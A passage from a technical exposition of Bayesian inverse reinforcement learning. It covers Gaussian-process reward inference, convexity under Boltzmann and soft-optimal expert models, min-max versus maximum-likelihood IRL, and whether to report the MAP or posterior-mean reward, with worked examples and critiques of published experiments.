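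Softening the inequalities also avoids the zero reward that the QP returns when the prior mean is zero, because the likelihood keeps increasing after the expert's action equals the alternatives in value. Suppose that the observer sees the expert choose L over R only once, that σ = 1, and that each reward has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. If only the immediate rewards differ, the MAP estimate is about 0.36 for L and −0.36 for R.

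The problem is convex only while the kernel and noise parameters are fixed. Qiao and Beling also fit these parameters, κ, σ_a and σ, to the data by maximising an approximation to the probability of the observed preferences, averaged over the rewards. They alternate between fitting the rewards and fitting the parameters. The reward step is convex, but the whole procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best combination of rewards and parameters.

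### What the restriction to observed states gives up

The model avoids the union-of-cones problem by leaving the unobserved states out of the planning problem. In the example with L and R, an observer who sees only the first choice would drop u, x, y, w and z. Each action value would then be just the immediate reward for choosing that action. The observer would infer that the expert enjoys choosing L, without considering that L leads to x or y, and could no longer ask which of the two the expert wanted.

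Dropping states also distorts the comparison between actions that stay among the observed states and actions that leave them. Read literally, the formula for Q leaves out all rewards after an exit. If every reward is −1 and γ = 0.9, staying among the observed states forever is worth −10 and leaving at once is worth −1. If every reward is +1, the values are 10 and 1. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change which action looks best, which it could not do in the original problem. Zhu and colleagues' relaxation avoids this distortion by rescaling the rows.

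If the expert's policy never leads from observed states to unobserved ones, its value is exact, and only the values of alternatives that lead outside are inaccurate. The restriction to observed states causes the largest errors when the expert's actions lead to unobserved states, the same states that made the original problem non-convex.

Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, gives the best reason for some restriction of this kind. Standard Bayesian IRL tries to infer a reward for every state, even when the demonstrations provide very little information about most of them, so the sampler has to search a space with one dimension per state. Michini uses a kernel to limit the inference to states that resemble the visited ones. In simulations, this converged substantially faster with no loss in solution quality. Qiao's dissertation instead adds algorithms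 that also learn from the unobserved states.

### Predicting rewards in new states

Once the rewards for the observed states are available, the Gaussian process can extend them to a new state s*. The predicted reward for action a is

k_aᵀ(K_a + σ²I)⁻¹r̂_a,

where k_a lists the covariances between s* and the observed states, and r̂_a is the MAP estimate. This is a weighted sum of the estimated rewards, in which similar states usually count for more. Far from all the observed states, the covariances vanish and the prediction returns to the prior mean of zero. The observer can then assign a reward to every state and solve the full planning problem with it.

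The method also gives a variance for each prediction,

k_a(s*, s*) − k_aᵀ(K_a + σ²I)⁻¹k_a,

but this is easy to over-interpret. In ordinary regression, r̂_a would be a set of noisy measurements, and σ² would describe the noise. Here nobody has measured a reward. Once the parameters are fixed, the variance depends only on which states the observer saw, and not on what the expert did in them. Suppose a new state has a covariance of 0.6 with the one observed state in the example above. Its predicted reward for L is about 0.11 with a variance of 0.82, and the variance would be the same if the expert had chosen R. A proper account would include the observer's uncertainty about r̂_a, which can be large when a choice says little about the reward.

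The predictions also depend on the features. If x and y have similar features, the model predicts similar rewards for both, whichever one the expert was heading for. If the features do not reflect what the expert cares about, more data from the same states will not correct the predictions for other states.

### Tests on partial data

Qiao and Beling presented the method as GPIRL at the 2011 American Control Conference. They tested it on two small problems, the first of which was a grid world where a teacher travels to a goal square. They gave sampled trajectories to GPIRL and to Ng and Russell's linear method, then used the inferred rewards to solve 1,000 new problems with random starting squares. A trial succeeded if the learner reached the teacher's goal. GPIRL succeeded more often, especially with few trajectories, and its results varied less.

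Reaching the goal is a lenient test, because a learner can get there by a poor route. The choice of competitor also favoured GPIRL, because Ng and Russell's linear program requires a complete policy and was not given one. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler can handle missing states, so it would have been a more informative comparison.

The second test used an under-powered car in a U-shaped valley. The car cannot climb out directly, so it must reverse up one slope to gather speed for the other. Qiao and Beling divided position and velocity into 60 or 120 states and gave GPIRL the teacher's choices in only half of them. They measured how many steps the car needed to escape from various starting conditions. A policy based on the recovered reward performed about as well as one based on the true reward.

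This is better evidence that the predictions work, because the car had to pass through states for which GPIRL had no observed choices. The problem also suits the method, because position and velocity are the natural features and, if the unobserved states were scattered among the observed ones, the model only had to interpolate. The test did not compare GPIRL with another method, so it does not show how much of the success was due to the Gaussian process.

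Yang and colleagues later applied GPIRL to real traders in the E-mini S&P 500 futures market, where a month of records could not be expected to show every trader's choice in all 243 market states. They inferred rewards from 80 samples of behaviour for each of ten accounts and trained a standard classifier to tell the accounts apart in pairs. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time with GPIRL's rewards and 60.4% with rewards from the linear method, compared with 50% for guessing. GPIRL's rewards clearly contain a consistent pattern for each trader. But GPIRL produces a reward for every action in every state, while the linear method produces one per state, so the classifier had far more inputs with GPIRL. It could also succeed if the rewards only re-encoded each trader's habits and did not capture what the trader wanted.

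In *Gaussian processes non-linear inverse reinforcement learning*, Qiao and Lin (2021) kept the convex formulation and reported better results than other IRL methods with fewer demonstrations, in discrete and continuous state spaces. They also combined it with a method for learning unknown dynamics.

### Another method called GPIRL

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), published the same year as the conference paper, introduced a different method under the same name. Its Gaussian process also maps features to rewards, and its kernel has the minus sign. The kernel gives each feature its own learned weight, so irrelevant features can drop out.

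The main difference is how the two methods treat the expert's policy. Levine and colleagues do not fix it. For each candidate reward they solve a softened planning problem over the whole state space, in which the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a,

and the expert takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Unobserved states therefore stay in the model, with behaviour that depends on the candidate reward. In the example, the observer would again learn that L is attractive because of where it leads. But the value of u is now a smoothed version of the larger of its two continuations, so if the record stops at u, the two competing explanations can return. Levine and colleagues also note that their objective is generally not convex when they learn the kernel parameters, and they restart the search from several random points to reduce the risk of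 a poor local optimum.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects. A square had a positive reward if it was close to objects of two particular colours, and a negative one if it was close to the first colour only. From 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, which could have covered at most an eighth of the 1,024 squares, the method learned rewards that produced policies as good as those from the true reward. The learned rewards also worked on new grids with the objects rearranged, which is a harder test of prediction than the half-observed valley. The simulated expert behaved exactly as the likelihood assumes, though they also used human demonstrations in a driving task. Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, later reported better results on the same two benchmarks with a model that learns its own representation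 of the features along with the reward.

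## Whether the problem stays convex when the expert makes mistakes

Qiao and Beling's preference-graph model allows for noise and is still convex, because it computes every value under one fixed policy taken from the data. The Boltzmann likelihood instead uses Q*, the value of each action under the best policy for the candidate reward. This alone makes the problem nonconvex, even with complete data.

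### Where the Boltzmann likelihood loses convexity

Q* is the maximum of linear functions of the rewards, one for each policy, so it is convex in the rewards. Choi and Kim state this as a theorem for both V* and Q*.

The negative log-likelihood of one observed choice a in state s is

log Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′)) − αQ*(s, a), summing over all actions a′.

The first term is convex. The second is the negative of a convex function, so it curves downward, and their sum can curve either way.

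In the example with L and R, L leads to u, where the agent chooses between x and y, and R leads to z. With γ = 0.9, L is better than R by 8.1[max(r_x, r_y) − r_z]. Suppose α = 1 and the observer sees only the choice of L. The negative log-likelihood is 0.69 at the rewards (r_x, r_y, r_z) = (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) but 4.07 at their midpoint, so it is not convex. With a Gaussian prior of mean (0, 0, 1) and Σ = I, the MAP estimates (0.65, 0, 0.35) and (0, 0.65, 0.35) are equally good, and the starting point determines which one a gradient method finds.

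The hard likelihood had the same difficulty here because the choice at u was missing. Suppose the observer also sees the expert go from u to x. The feasible set under the hard likelihood is then a convex cone, but the Boltzmann negative log-likelihood is not convex. It is 4.44 at (0.52, 0.48, 1) and 4.80 at (0.48, 0.52, 1), and its value at the midpoint is 4.76, whereas a convex function could not exceed the average of 4.62 there. Allowing for mistakes therefore makes the problem nonconvex even though no choice is missing.

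The original two-state example hides this problem, because the difference between its two Q* values is 0.9(r₁ − r₂) for every reward.

Choi and Kim still use gradient ascent to maximize the posterior. They prove that V* and Q* are differentiable almost everywhere, so the non-differentiable points, where the optimal policy changes, rarely interfere with the ascent. They acknowledge that the method may stop at a local optimum, although the optima it found in their experiments were useful.

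### Paying the agent for randomness

Another model of an imperfect expert behaves better. In entropy-regularised control, the agent collects its reward at each step plus β times the entropy of its action probabilities,

−Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summing over the actions a.

Entropy measures randomness. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log 2, about 0.69, if it chooses evenly between two. The best policy for this combined objective is called soft-optimal, and it satisfies

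V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected V of the next state. Levine and colleagues' softened planning problem is the case β = 1. For any β > 0 there is exactly one soft-optimal policy, and it gives every action some probability, so a mistake by the expert never rules out a reward completely.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the bonus as a way to treat the expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists derive the same formulas by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent responds to random shocks to its preferences that the observer cannot see, so its deliberate choices look random to the observer. As with α in the Boltzmann model, β cannot be distinguished from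 the scale of the rewards using behaviour alone, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of setting β to 1.

The soft-optimal and Boltzmann models are easy to confuse because both turn values into probabilities with an exponential, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines them separately. A Boltzmann expert values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, even though those choices will also include mistakes. In the soft-optimal model, the expert expects to randomise later and counts that randomness as a benefit when it values an action.

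Boltzmann and soft-optimal experts can differ in which action they are more likely to choose. In the example with L and R, suppose x and y have rewards of 0 and z has a reward of 0.05, so that R is the better choice. With α = 1, a Boltzmann expert chooses L 40% of the time. With β = 1, a soft-optimal expert chooses L 55% of the time, because L leads to a state with two options rather than one, and the extra option earns an entropy bonus. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that such policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability. An observer who applies the wrong model could therefore misread a preference for having more options as a preference for x or y.

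### Min-max IRL

The soft-optimal model leads to a method that is convex under any dynamics. For each candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve. Min-max IRL chooses r to minimise

J*(r) − (the expert's average total reward under r).

This is the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best regularised policy. The formula omits the expert's own entropy bonus, which does not depend on r and so would not affect the choice. The name comes from treating the problem as a game, as *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) does. One player picks a policy to maximise the total, and the other picks a reward to make the expert look as good as possible.

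For any fixed policy, the expected total reward is linear in r and the entropy bonus is constant. J* is the maximum of their sum over all policies, so it is convex. The expert's record enters the loss only through the total reward it earned, which is linear in r, so the whole loss is convex. With the Boltzmann likelihood, the loss term for the observed action instead depends on its Q*, which includes the best possible future, and this makes the term concave in r.

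Raising the reward for an action in some state raises J* in proportion to how often the soft-optimal policy takes that action there, and raises the expert's total in proportion to how often the expert takes it. The slope of the loss therefore depends on the difference between these two frequencies, which match at a minimum away from any bounds.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, developed by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, starts from this matching condition. Gleave and Toyer derive it for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Among all policies whose average feature totals equal the expert's, the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual choices. Each matching constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty for violating it, and these multipliers are the reward weights. The resulting dual problem is min-max IRL.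 The distinction between causal and ordinary entropy matters when transitions are random. The ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory also counts the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

### What separates min-max IRL from maximum likelihood

The soft-optimal model assigns a probability to every choice, so an observer could also fit it by maximum likelihood. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) work out exactly how the two methods are related for trajectories with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

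The formula for the soft-optimal policy gives the negative log-probability of one choice, multiplied by β, as V(s) − Q(s, a). This equals the value of the current state, minus the reward, minus the expected value of the next state. Adding these terms along a trajectory, and adding and subtracting the value of each state the expert actually reached, makes most of the values cancel. With a fixed starting state, what remains is

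β × (negative log-likelihood) = [J*(r) − total reward] + Σ [V(next state) − expected V(next state)].

The first bracket is the min-max loss for that trajectory. The sum measures the expert's luck, meaning how much better the states it reached were than expected.

Luck averages to zero given a state and an action, whatever policy the expert follows. In expectation, the min-max loss is therefore β times the negative log-likelihood, and both methods have the same solutions. If transitions are deterministic, there is no luck and the two losses agree on any data set, so maximum likelihood is convex too. This also holds when the starting state is random, because the likelihood then matches a min-max loss whose starting states are the ones in the data.

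The terms cancel only if the normalising term of each choice is the same V that the agent uses for planning. They do not cancel in the Boltzmann model, because the agent plans with a maximum but chooses with an exponential. The record must also run to the end. Otherwise the value of the last state remains with a minus sign, which is why a record that stops at u can leave two competing explanations in Levine and colleagues' model.

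Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a second equivalence that holds even when transitions are random. Fitting action probabilities p directly, without planning, gives the same answer as min-max IRL with rewards of the form β log p(a|s). Under such a reward every state has a soft value of zero, so it doesn't matter which state a random transition leads to. Any imitation of the expert therefore corresponds to some reward, and IRL adds information only by restricting which rewards are allowed.

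### A counterexample with two states and two steps

When transitions are random and data are finite, the maximum likelihood problem can be non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof uses an expert who starts in state p with β = 1. On the first step, a safe action always leads to state q, and a gamble leads to p or q with probability ½ each. On the second step, one action earns θ_p in state p or θ_q in state q, and the other earns nothing. The data are a single trajectory in which the expert gambles, lands in q and takes the action that earns θ_q.

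The soft values on the second step are log(1 + exp θ_p) and log(1 + exp θ_q). The negative log-likelihoods at two rewards and their midpoint are below, each split into the two parts of the decomposition.

| Reward (θ_p, θ_q) | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 | 0.946 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 | 1.054 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.643 | 0.275 | 1.368 |

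The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so the function is not even quasiconvex, a weaker property than convexity that requires only that no point between two others be worse than both. The min-max loss is lowest at the midpoint, so luck alone causes this failure. At (−1, 3), state q is much better than p, so gambling is a poor choice and landing in q is very lucky.

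*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that maximum causal entropy and maximum likelihood IRL are equivalent for linear rewards as trajectories become very long. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) concludes from a similar duality that maximising the likelihood is a concave problem, equivalent to minimising a convex function. Both claims hold for the expected log-likelihood, but the counterexample rules them out for a finite record with random transitions.

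This example does not show that gradient methods fail, because raising θ_p always improves the likelihood, so there is no false optimum to get stuck in. Some non-convex problems satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only at a global minimum, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) relies on that condition for a related objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether maximum likelihood IRL is tractable when transitions are random.

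### How quickly the min-max estimate improves

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error of the min-max estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Earlier analyses had guaranteed only that the excess loss falls like 1/√n. They assume that:

- the reward is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features, with weights inside a ball of known size;
- the trajectories are independent and n is above a certain threshold;
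- the loss curves upward in every direction at the best weights.

The last assumption excludes combinations of features that never affect behaviour, such as a constant reward, though an observer can also remove those combinations and apply the theorem to the rest. The expert need not visit every state or be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If it is not soft-optimal for any of them, the theorem compares the estimate with the best available approximation.

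The fast rate arises because the data enter the loss only through a linear term, so sampling error changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature. A slope error of order 1/√n moves the minimum by a similar amount, which raises the loss by only about 1/n because the loss is nearly quadratic there. Most of the proof shows that the curvature changes gradually enough for this approximation to hold. The theorem gives the same rate for the squared error in the weights, with more emphasis on directions where the loss curves steeply, and for the extra divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. The unsquared error in the weights still shrinks at the ordinary 1/√n rate, so halving it takes about four times as many trajectories.

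If transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. With random transitions, min-max IRL stays convex but can need more data than maximum likelihood, because the expert's total reward depends partly on luck and the min-max loss, unlike the likelihood, does not correct for it. In the same units, the effective dimension is d for maximum likelihood and at least d for min-max IRL. In the two-step example, if the true θ_p and θ_q are both zero, these dimensions are 2 and 2.5, so min-max IRL needs about a quarter more trajectories for the same accuracy when n is large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not know whether any method can be both statistically optimal and tractable under random transitions, and they tested none of this in experiments.

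### Adding a Gaussian prior

An observer with a Gaussian prior can add its penalty to the min-max loss L(r), averaged over n trajectories, and minimise

(n/β)L(r) + ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ).

Both terms are convex, and the second, the prior, curves upward in every direction, so there is exactly one minimum. Without the prior, the loss may have no minimum. In the counterexample, the expert gambled and landed in q every time, a record no policy can match on average. If the reward can also include a term for gambling, some rewards make the expert appear to beat the best policy by an arbitrarily large margin, so the min-max loss has no lower bound.

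When transitions are deterministic and the records complete, this sum is the negative log posterior, up to a constant, and its minimiser is a true MAP estimate. This fails when transitions are random, because the min-max loss does not account for the randomness in the transitions. Exponentiating the negative loss then does not give a probability distribution over trajectories. In the counterexample, the resulting weights add up to 1.13 under the reward (2, 4) and 1.22 under (−1, 3), instead of 1. Under Choi and Kim's broad definition of a likelihood, the minimiser could still be called a MAP estimate, but the observer would not be applying Bayes' rule to the soft-optimal model.

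The difference between min-max and maximum likelihood estimation matters most for judging how uncertain the estimate is. If the model is correct, both estimates approach the same reward as data accumulate. But the min-max estimate varies more from sample to sample than the maximum likelihood estimate does, and the curvature of the scaled min-max loss reflects only the precision of maximum likelihood. An observer who used this curvature to approximate a posterior would be overconfident.

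The alternative is to keep the true likelihood and accept that the problem may not be convex, though a tight enough prior can make it convex. With the single trajectory in the counterexample and independent priors on θ_p and θ_q, the negative log posterior is convex if each prior has a variance of at most 8. If each variance is 25, it is not convex, whatever the prior mean.

Neither of these objectives is a QP, because J* contains logarithms of sums of exponentials. Setting β to zero gives one. In the notation of the discounted problem, the program is

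minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) + C(dᵀv − eᵀr)

subject to v ≥ r + γP_a v for every action a,

where d contains the probabilities of the starting states, e contains the expert's average discounted visits to each state, and C sets the price of a shortfall. Mistakes now raise the objective instead of making the problem infeasible, much as slack variables do in a soft-margin program. But the old weakness returns. Unless the expert was lucky enough to beat the best policy under some reward, a prior mean of zero again produces a reward of zero. With β > 0, this happens only if the expert's visits match those of an agent acting at random.

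There is also a QP for a soft-optimal expert whose action probabilities the observer knows exactly. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the rewards consistent with such a policy are those of the form

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P_a(s, s′)V(s′), summing over the next state s′,

for any choice of V. (They set β = 1 and let rewards change over time.) These equations are linear in r and V together, so any convex penalty on r gives a convex problem. Shehab and colleagues prefer rewards that change rarely or depend on few features, but a Gaussian prior would give a QP with equations where Qiao and Beling have inequalities.

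Suppose the expert in the two-state example moves to state 1 with probability 0.9 from either state, and that γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Then r₁ − r₂ must equal (log 9)/0.9, about 2.44, and a prior with mean zero and Σ = I gives the reward (1.22, −1.22). If the probabilities were 0.9 from one state and 0.8 from the other, no state-only reward would satisfy the equations, although rewards that depend on the action can always satisfy them. The equations are also undefined if the observer estimates π from a record in which the expert never takes some action, because they then contain the logarithm of zero. For estimated policies, Shehab and colleagues relax the equations to allow for sampling error.

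## Whether to report the most probable reward or the average one

Qiao and Beling report the reward with the highest posterior density, while Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean. The two estimates differ because the expert's choices make the posterior lopsided. Which one is better depends on how the observer models the expert and what the estimate is for.

### The case for the mean

If the observer wants the estimate r̂ to be close to the true reward, and measures closeness by squared distance, the expected error is

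E‖r − r̂‖² = ‖r̂ − E[r]‖² + (a term that does not depend on r̂),

so the posterior mean is the best choice. With absolute errors, the best choice is the median of each reward. MAP estimation is the limiting case of a 0–1 loss, as the encyclopedia article *Maximum a posteriori estimation* notes. Under that loss, every estimate outside a tiny neighbourhood of the truth is equally bad, which few people who want to know a reward would accept.

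Often the observer wants a good policy more than an accurate reward. Ramachandran and Amir address this in their Theorem 3, which says that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected policy loss. Under a fixed policy π, value is discounted visits times rewards, so it is linear in the rewards. If w(s, π) lists the visits to each state from s, the value of π is w(s, π)·r, and its average over the posterior is

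E[w(s, π)·r] = w(s, π)·E[r].

A policy's visits to each state depend on the policy and the dynamics, not on the reward, so they stay the same when we average over rewards. A policy's average value is therefore its value under the average reward, E[r], and the optimal policy for E[r] has the highest average value from every state. The loss of a policy π in state s is the best achievable value for the true reward minus the value of π. The average of the best achievable value is the same for every π, so the optimal policy for E[r] also minimises the expected loss in every state.

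Ramachandran and Amir say that the result holds when the total loss is any p-norm of the vector of losses, but their proof works only for p = 1, where the losses are added. For a counterexample with p = ∞, where the total is the largest loss, suppose two rewards are equally probable. In state A, going left is better by 1.1 under the first reward and worse by 1 under the second. In state B, going left is better by 1 under the first and worse by 1.1 under the second. The mean reward favours left in A and right in B, which gives a largest loss of 1 under either reward. Going left in both states gives no loss under the first reward and a largest loss of 1.1 under the second, so the expected largest loss is 0.55.

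The theorem also assumes that the posterior is right, that the apprentice knows the dynamics, and that it learns nothing more about the reward while acting. A poor posterior can make the mean reward badly misleading. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) inferred rewards for the Atari game Beam Rider from ranked demonstrations. A policy that did nothing had a mean predicted return of 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players, but it actually scored zero.

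The linearity argument also holds when the apprentice acts in a different environment from the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, extend it to new dynamics and cost constraints. They criticise planning with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set as too optimistic, because it succeeds only if that reward happens to be suitable. Instead, they average the rewards over a bounded part of the set. For an optimal expert and rewards that depend on the action, they choose bounds that give every deterministic policy an equal volume of rewards. After rescaling, the average reward is then 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

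This average requires no sampling, but it captures little of the expert's goal, which is the reason to infer a reward. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions in a test on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy from the average reward still favored the expert's original actions. An expert trying to reach a particular square would presumably have switched to the opposite arrows.

### Choi and Kim's objection

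Choi and Kim argue that the expert's policy may not be optimal under the posterior mean reward. The mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many under which the policy is not optimal, and these can pull it out of the feasible reward set. The MAP estimate is the single most probable reward function, so it involves no averaging.

The example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and a₂ always leads to state 1. The true rewards are (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1), so a₁ is optimal everywhere. The observer sees optimal actions for all five states, knows that the three middle rewards are zero, and has to estimate r₁ and r₅. The priors are N(0.1, 1) for r₁ and N(1, 1) for r₅, with both rewards restricted to between 0 and 1. With these priors and the Boltzmann likelihood, the posterior mean falls outside the feasible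 set and makes a₂ the better action in state 1. With a uniform prior, it makes a₂ better in state 2 as well. The MAP estimate gives the right policy under both priors.

This is a serious mistake, because an agent that takes a₂ in state 1 stays there forever. If we assume that a move off either end of the chain leaves the agent where it is, staying in state 1 is worth 1.0 under the true reward, while following the expert's policy from state 1 is worth about 2.1.

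Choi and Kim find the result striking because they set the prior mean to the true reward, (r₁, r₅) = (0.1, 1). But restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 moves the prior mean to about (0.47, 0.54) and leaves the peak at the true reward. The feasible set requires r₁ to be at most about 0.26 times r₅, so the mean starts well outside it, while the MAP estimate starts at the right answer.

The evidence may also have been weak. Choi and Kim do not give the confidence parameter α for this example. If α was 1, even an expert with the rewards that most strongly favour a₁ (r₁ = 0 and r₅ = 1) would choose a₁ in state 1 only 55% of the time, so observing that choice once would hardly move the mean.

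The example does not contradict Theorem 3, which concerns the average loss over all the rewards possible under the posterior. Choi and Kim evaluate the policies under only one of those rewards, the one at the peak of the prior. Even so, they used the example again in their 2015 paper, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats their objection.

### The gridworld and racetrack tests

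Choi and Kim also compared the estimates on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, which they divided into regions with one reward weight each. Moves failed with probability 0.3, in which case they went in a random direction, and γ was 0.99. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.1, and each data set contained ten trajectories of 50 steps. They computed the mean with Ramachandran and Amir's method and the MAP estimate with gradient ascent, using the same likelihood and prior for both. The table gives averages over ten data sets. Reward error is the distance between the true and estimated weights.

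| Grid | Weights | Prior | Reward error: mean | Reward error: MAP | Policy loss: mean | Policy loss: MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 24 × 24 | 36 | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
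| 24 × 24 | 144 | True Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | True Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | True Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With the true Gaussian prior, MAP had lower reward error and policy loss than the mean, though mostly by small margins. With the uniform prior, the mean had the lower reward error in all four cases and the lower policy loss in one of them. Choi and Kim's statement that MAP was "consistently better" on both measures therefore holds only for the Gaussian prior.

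The Gaussian results are puzzling, because with the correct prior and likelihood the exact posterior mean cannot have a larger expected squared error than any other estimate. One possible reason is that the data came from the expert's policy, which was apparently optimal, while the Boltzmann likelihood models an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. Another is that the sampler had not converged. On the smallest problem, switching from the uniform prior to the true one raised the mean's policy loss from 1.38 to 2.21, which suggests an inaccurate average or chance variation over ten data sets. The results support choosing gradient ascent over that sampler more strongly than they support choosing the mode over the mean.

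In a second test, a simulated race car had 3,150 states but only five reward weights. For an expert who liked speed, the estimated reward for high speed was 0.32 with the mean and 0.29 with MAP, both about three times the true value of 0.10. The mean's slightly larger error made the car spend much longer driving fast around the track. It took 33 steps to reach the goal, compared with 25 with MAP and 20 for the expert. For an expert who preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered the expert's policy.

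Later evidence does not favour MAP. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* compares the mean and MAP rewards on five Atari games, again with rewards learned from ranked demonstrations. The mean reward led to higher scores in three games and the MAP reward in two. The gap was clearly larger than the variation between plays only in Enduro (488 against 135) and Seaquest (735 against 606), where the mean reward led to the higher score.

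### Under a hard likelihood the mean stays feasible

Choi and Kim's objection concerns rewards that contradict the expert but still have some posterior probability. Qiao and Beling's hard likelihood gives such rewards zero probability, so every reward left in the posterior satisfies each of Ng and Russell's inequalities, g·r ≥ 0. The feasible set defined by these inequalities is convex, so it also contains the posterior mean.

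The posterior mean also avoids the boundary of the feasible set. When that set has a nonempty interior, almost every reward in the posterior satisfies each nontrivial inequality strictly, and so does the mean. The trivial inequalities come from actions with exactly the same effects as the expert's, which tie under any state-only reward. Apart from these ties, the posterior mean makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, whatever the prior mean is. The quadratic program's solution does this only if the prior mean already does.

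The two-state example shows the difference in numbers. The expert's choices require r₁ ≥ r₂. With Σ = I, the difference d = r₁ − r₂ and the sum r₁ + r₂ are independent under the prior, and each has variance 2. The behaviour restricts d to be non-negative and says nothing about the sum, which keeps its prior mean of μ₁ + μ₂. If m = μ₁ − μ₂, the mean of the truncated difference is

E[d | d ≥ 0] = m + √2 φ(m/√2)/Φ(m/√2),

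where φ is again the standard Gaussian density and Φ its cumulative probability. This follows from writing d = m + √2t, where t is a standard Gaussian variable. The condition d ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −m/√2, and the integral of tφ(t) over that range is φ(m/√2).

For μ = (0, 0), the fraction is 0.399/0.5, so d has a mean of 1.13. The sum has a mean of 0, so the posterior mean is (0.56, −0.56). For μ = (0, 1), m is −1 and the fraction is 0.311/0.240, so d has a mean of 0.83. The sum has a mean of 1, so the posterior mean is (0.92, 0.08). Both posterior means correctly favour state 1, whereas the MAP estimates, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), gave the two states equal reward. In the three-state example, a prior mean of zero gives a posterior mean of (0.85, −0.42, −0.42). These rewards have the same proportions as those from the program that required a margin of 1, but computing them doesn't involve choosing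 a margin.

The expert who always switches leaves no posterior mean to report, because the feasible set then has zero prior probability.

### When the expert makes mistakes or some choices are missing

Under the Boltzmann likelihood, both the posterior mean and the MAP estimate can fall outside the feasible set when the evidence is weak. With μ = (0, 1) again and one observation of each state, both estimates are about (0.46, 0.54) at α = 0.5, so state 2 still has the higher reward. At α = 1, the mean is about (0.74, 0.26) and the MAP estimate about (0.72, 0.28), so state 1 has the higher reward in both. Choosing the mode therefore does not generally prevent the estimate from contradicting the expert. As α grows, the posterior approaches the truncated Gaussian and the mean moves inside the feasible set. In the five-state chain, the mean would approach about (0.09, 0.69), where a₁ is optimal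 in every state.

When some of the expert's choices are unobserved, the posterior mean can fall outside the feasible set even under the hard likelihood, because the set may no longer be convex. In the earlier example, L led to a choice between x and y, R led to z, and the observer saw only that the expert chose L. With μ = (0, 0, 2) and Σ = I, the posterior mean for (x, y, z) is about (0.61, 0.61, 0.77). Under this reward, R is the better choice, although the expert chose L.

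Yet R is also the right choice for an apprentice that has to act on this posterior. The expert knows which of x and y is worth having, but the apprentice doesn't, so it can expect 0.61 from either one and 0.77 from z. An apprentice that knows less than the expert is sometimes right to disagree with it, so inconsistency with the demonstration is not by itself a reason to reject the mean. It would be a reason if the aim were to describe the expert, because the mean doesn't show that the expert probably valued one of x and y highly.

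### Matching the estimate to its use

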